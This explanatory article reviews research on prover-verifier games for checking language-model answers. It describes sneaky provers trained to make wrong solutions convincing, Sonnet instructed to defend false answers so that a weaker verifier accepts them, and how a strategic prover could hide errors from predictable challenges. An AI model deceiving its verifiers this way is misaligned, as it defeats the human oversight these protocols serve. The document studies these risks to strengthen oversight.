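Whether the players have reason to behave this way depends on who chooses a strategy first. Suppose the prover chooses first and half of the pluses are blue. The prover's penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "blue". If the prover commits to sending useful positions, the verifier learns to answer with, say, 99% confidence. The penalty is 0.01 for a blue plus and 4.6 for a red one, or about 2.3 on average. If the prover sends meaningless positions, the verifier can only give "blue"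 a probability of 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by telling the verifier nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

If the verifier chooses first, it can commit to looking at the position it receives and answering yes only if it sees a blue plus there. The prover's best reply is to send the correct position whenever the plus is blue. When the plus is red, no message will help the prover. The verifier then makes no errors, so it has no reason to prefer another rule. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader, in which the verifier chooses its best rule knowing that the prover will choose the best reply.

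Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses first and in when the players see the question. The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems in only two versions, and in both the verifier chooses its rule before the prover does and before it sees the question. A verifier that already knows the question can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that question, without learning to check proofs. If both players choose at once, every valid proof system is an equilibrium, but so are some useless pairs of strategies, such as the prover sending noise and the verifier ignoring it, because neither gains by changing alone.

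The definition of an interactive proof uses the same order, since the prover may know the verifier's program before it chooses a strategy.

In training, Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn, because finding the leader's best choice takes a lot of computation. They then froze the verifier and tried to fool it, either by training the prover further or by searching directly for the most convincing messages. In the experiment with the plus signs, the verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a prover whose goal was always the right answer also accepted every true claim, but it rejected no false ones. (The tables label these rejection rates "precision", but the captions call them specificity. A verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision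 of zero.) Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept other false proofs that are hard to find.

### Learning to ask questions

*Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Hammond and Adam-Day, extends the game to conversations in which the verifier can ask questions. It also shows that in the one-message game, equilibria are guaranteed to be valid proof systems, and vice versa, only if the players' strategies are restricted, for example by excluding provers that act at random.

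Hammond and Adam-Day restore the link by scoring the players on the verifier's highest error rate for any input instead of its average. Suppose one verifier is always wrong on 1% of programs and always right on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of error on every program. The first has the better average, but its worst error rate is 100%, and repetition doesn't lower it. The second can run five times with fresh randomness and take a majority vote, which brings its error rate below 1% on every program.

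Training usually reduces the average error, which limits the worst-case error only if the problem is regular enough. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for inputs on which the verifier fails. They did not use this method in their experiments, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the models they trained.

The experiments compared several protocols. The last column of the table gives the class of claims that each could prove with ideal players.

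| Protocol | Provers | Does the verifier ask questions? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Anil and colleagues | one | no | NP |
| Debate | two opponents | judges the exchange | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | one | yes | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | two, kept apart | yes | NEXP |

The first task was to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices each were isomorphic. The researchers limited the verifier's network so that it could not classify every pair correctly on its own. When it could question one prover, it learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which suits a simple strategy where the verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks the prover for a matching vertex in the other. The verifier cannot ask such a question in the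 one-message game, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers.

They also trained a zero-knowledge version on this task, with a simulator trained to imitate the conversations and a second verifier trained to make them hard to imitate. The more the prover's reward depended on the simulator's success, the less information the conversations tended to leak.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. The researchers used a language model to insert subtle bugs into half of a set of correct solutions to programming problems. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned both on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Under every protocol, the verifier was modestly more accurate than one trained alone. The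 gains were largest, about 11%, for the neural interactive proofs with one and two provers.

To measure the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had clearly fewer such items than the verifier alone, and the version with two separate provers had the fewest. However, the verifier trained alone rarely accepted anything at first, and training only on its correct verdicts reinforced this tendency. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the true labels during training, its accuracy rose considerably, so part of the 11% may be due to the training method rather than the questions.

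### Solutions that are easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a prover-verifier game to make written solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. They told a large language model to act as either a helpful or a sneaky prover. The helpful prover received the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier model, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

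In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds, and the provers then learned to convince the new verifier. Over time, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems.

The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately, so the method also produced a model whose errors people were more likely to miss.

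The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, although people found that model's solutions hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax". The helpful prover was still more accurate than the model before training.

Their definition of soundness covers only provers from the same model family as the helpful prover, so it gives no guarantee about a more capable model released later. Their theorem linking this definition to equilibria assumes that the family contains every possible deterministic prover, which no real family of language models does. The training also needs problems with known answers.

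*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes using two models to avoid the legibility tax. A solver first learns only to answer correctly. A translator then learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker system can check them, without changing the answers. The solver loses no accuracy because its training ends before the translator's begins. But the translator must also be faithful when the solver is wrong, since a translation that hid the error would make the wrong answer more convincing.

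### Deciding when to abstain

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) use the conversation between prover and verifier to decide whether a system should report or withhold an answer. They do not train the models. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five subclaims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim that looks weakest. The conversation lasts up to 12 turns. The system reports the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

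The researchers state that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer to this protocol, because language models can defend wrong answers and overlook errors. They therefore tested whether the reported answers were more accurate than the withheld ones. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge.

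| Test | Prover and verifier | Answers reported | Correct if reported | Correct if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | The same, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
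| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA, the verdict separated right answers from wrong ones well for two of the three pairs, but the Gemini pair's answers were nearly always right whether it reported or withheld them. On the harder test, the answers Haiku accepted were less accurate than those it rejected. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the verdict was clearly of no use there. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

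A simpler method did about as well. When the researchers asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept only unanimous answers, 72% of questions had one, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Both percentages are higher than the protocol's with at least one challenge, though the simpler method used eight model calls instead of about six.

Sedoc and colleagues also claim that the reversal on the harder test can warn users, without any known answers, that the questions are too hard for the verifier. But computing the difference in accuracy requires knowing which answers are right, as they acknowledge in their later paper, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. That paper also gives noticeably different figures for the first pair in the table, with 93.5% correct among the 55% of answers reported.

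### When can a person do the checking?

The later paper is about when a person can be an effective verifier. In its main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

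The single-prover protocols in the previous section treat a person's judgments as correct by definition. Here the person may make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe each check with three numbers:

- q is the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply.

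A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and all n checks with probability at most (1 − c(1 − q))^n. A true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)^n. More checks therefore protect better against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail. A person is an effective verifier if some number of checks that she can finish before getting tired keeps the probabilities of both errors acceptably low.

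Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two 20 × 20 matrices A and B. A person can check this without multiplying A and B by picking a random list t of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the results differ with probability at least 1/2. The paper assumes that a person using a calculation tool does each check correctly about 99% of the time and that the model replies adequately 99% of the time. With five checks, the person then accepts a false claim less than 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. If the targets are 5% and 90%, four checks would accept too many false claims and six would reject too many true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly would be an exact test, but the paper assumes the person does this with 94% reliability, so they could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time.

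These reliability figures are assumptions. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as the paper assumes, it would meet both targets too.

The schedule is a less favourable case. Ten sessions give 100 requirements, and a single conflict may violate only one of them. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, she must require 332 random checks to pass to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. But with that error rate, a true claim might pass all 332 less than once in 10^15 attempts. She would do better to check each of the 100 requirements once.

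Zhang, Foster and Sedoc tested no people, but they propose a study in which some participants review a whole argument at once, some check small pieces of fixed evidence, and some request the pieces from a model. Comparing the groups would show whether any benefit comes from asking questions or just from dividing the work.

### Errors that repeat

Repeating an interactive proof reduces its soundness error because the verifier makes new random choices each time. But a trained verifier's mistakes may come from its weights, which stay the same in every round. If the verifier has not learned that a certain chemical reaction is impossible, it can accept the same false claim every time. Sedoc and colleagues cite the usual error bound of q^T for T rounds, where q is the error of a single round, but this bound gives no protection against such a claim.

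The test with eight answers per question shows that such errors can be far from independent. Sonnet's answers were right about 79% of the time, but on 12 of the 198 questions it gave the same wrong answer all eight times. If each answer independently had a 21% chance of being wrong, all eight would be wrong on only about one question in 260,000.

A different model as verifier catches some of these errors. With at least one challenge, Haiku rejected eight of those 12 wrong answers, but it also rejected 27 right answers on which all eight attempts agreed. When Sonnet was both prover and verifier within one reply, the accuracy gap between reported and withheld answers fell from 29 percentage points to 14. Using a verifier from another company might help more. When GPT-5.5-pro replaced Flash-Lite as the verifier for Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gap rose from 7 points to 17. But GPT-5.5-pro also asked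 far more questions, and the prover could try up to six times, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of combining different models.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc drop the assumption that rounds are independent. Their bounds on q and c must instead hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. Each successful check multiplies an evidence score by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)), and the person accepts the claim when the score reaches a threshold such as 20. A false claim reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20.

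A fresh random choice from a complete list of requirements justifies such a bound on q. The bound on c has no comparable justification if the person misreads the same kind of record every time. Her average success rate is not enough, because she may still always get one type of check wrong. Nobody has established either bound for a language model that only judges whether an argument is convincing.

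### Provers that persuade

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also told Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false defences, or 6%. When the researchers added that the verifier was a smaller model and told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. In all 30 cases, Sonnet kept its original answer, so the system would have reported the false answer as reliable.

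In the ordinary runs, Haiku accepted 7 of the 47 answers that Sonnet first got wrong, or 15%. Sincere mistakes got past Haiku more often than deliberate lies, probably because they occur on the hardest questions, where Haiku is also weak. The lies covered all the questions, including easy ones. Neither figure is an upper limit on how often a prover trained specifically to fool Haiku could succeed.

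Adversarial training is one remedy. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier became more robust as it faced better sneaky provers, even against types of attack it had not seen in training. But the people in that study had no such training, and the sneaky prover's solutions fooled them more often. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such games train powerful models to mislead weaker ones, a skill that could be used to manipulate people.

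Another remedy is to ignore how convincing an argument sounds and count only the checks it passes. The organiser compares two times in the records, so she does not have to decide whether the model's account of the schedule is plausible. A prover can still influence her by presenting true records in a confusing way. The bound on c has to allow for this, and nobody has measured how much such presentation would lower a person's reliability.

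### Questions that the prover can predict

The protocol of Sedoc and colleagues assumes an honest prover, and they say that a strategic one could defeat it. The verifier challenges whichever subclaim looks weakest, so a strategic prover could make one subclaim look weak, prepare a good defence of it, and hide the real error elsewhere. If it had access to the verifier's model, it could rehearse the conversation. The protocol makes this harder by hiding the verifier's reasoning from the prover. In the version with several attempts, though, the prover receives a summary of why its earlier attempts failed.

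Zhang, Foster and Sedoc suggest mixing random questions with those that arise from the conversation. Before each round, the person fixes the probability λ of drawing the next question at random from the complete list. The prover sees the question but not how she chose it, so it cannot save its honest answers for the random ones. If a random question exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, then q is 1 − λρ, even if the prover has predicted every other question.

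The protection can require many more checks. If the conference organiser draws one question in five at random, each check is guaranteed only a 0.18% chance (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.01) of exposing a false schedule, so she would need 1,663 successful checks instead of 332. Her other questions may well find conflicts sooner, but they add nothing to the guarantee unless she can show how often they would expose a false claim.
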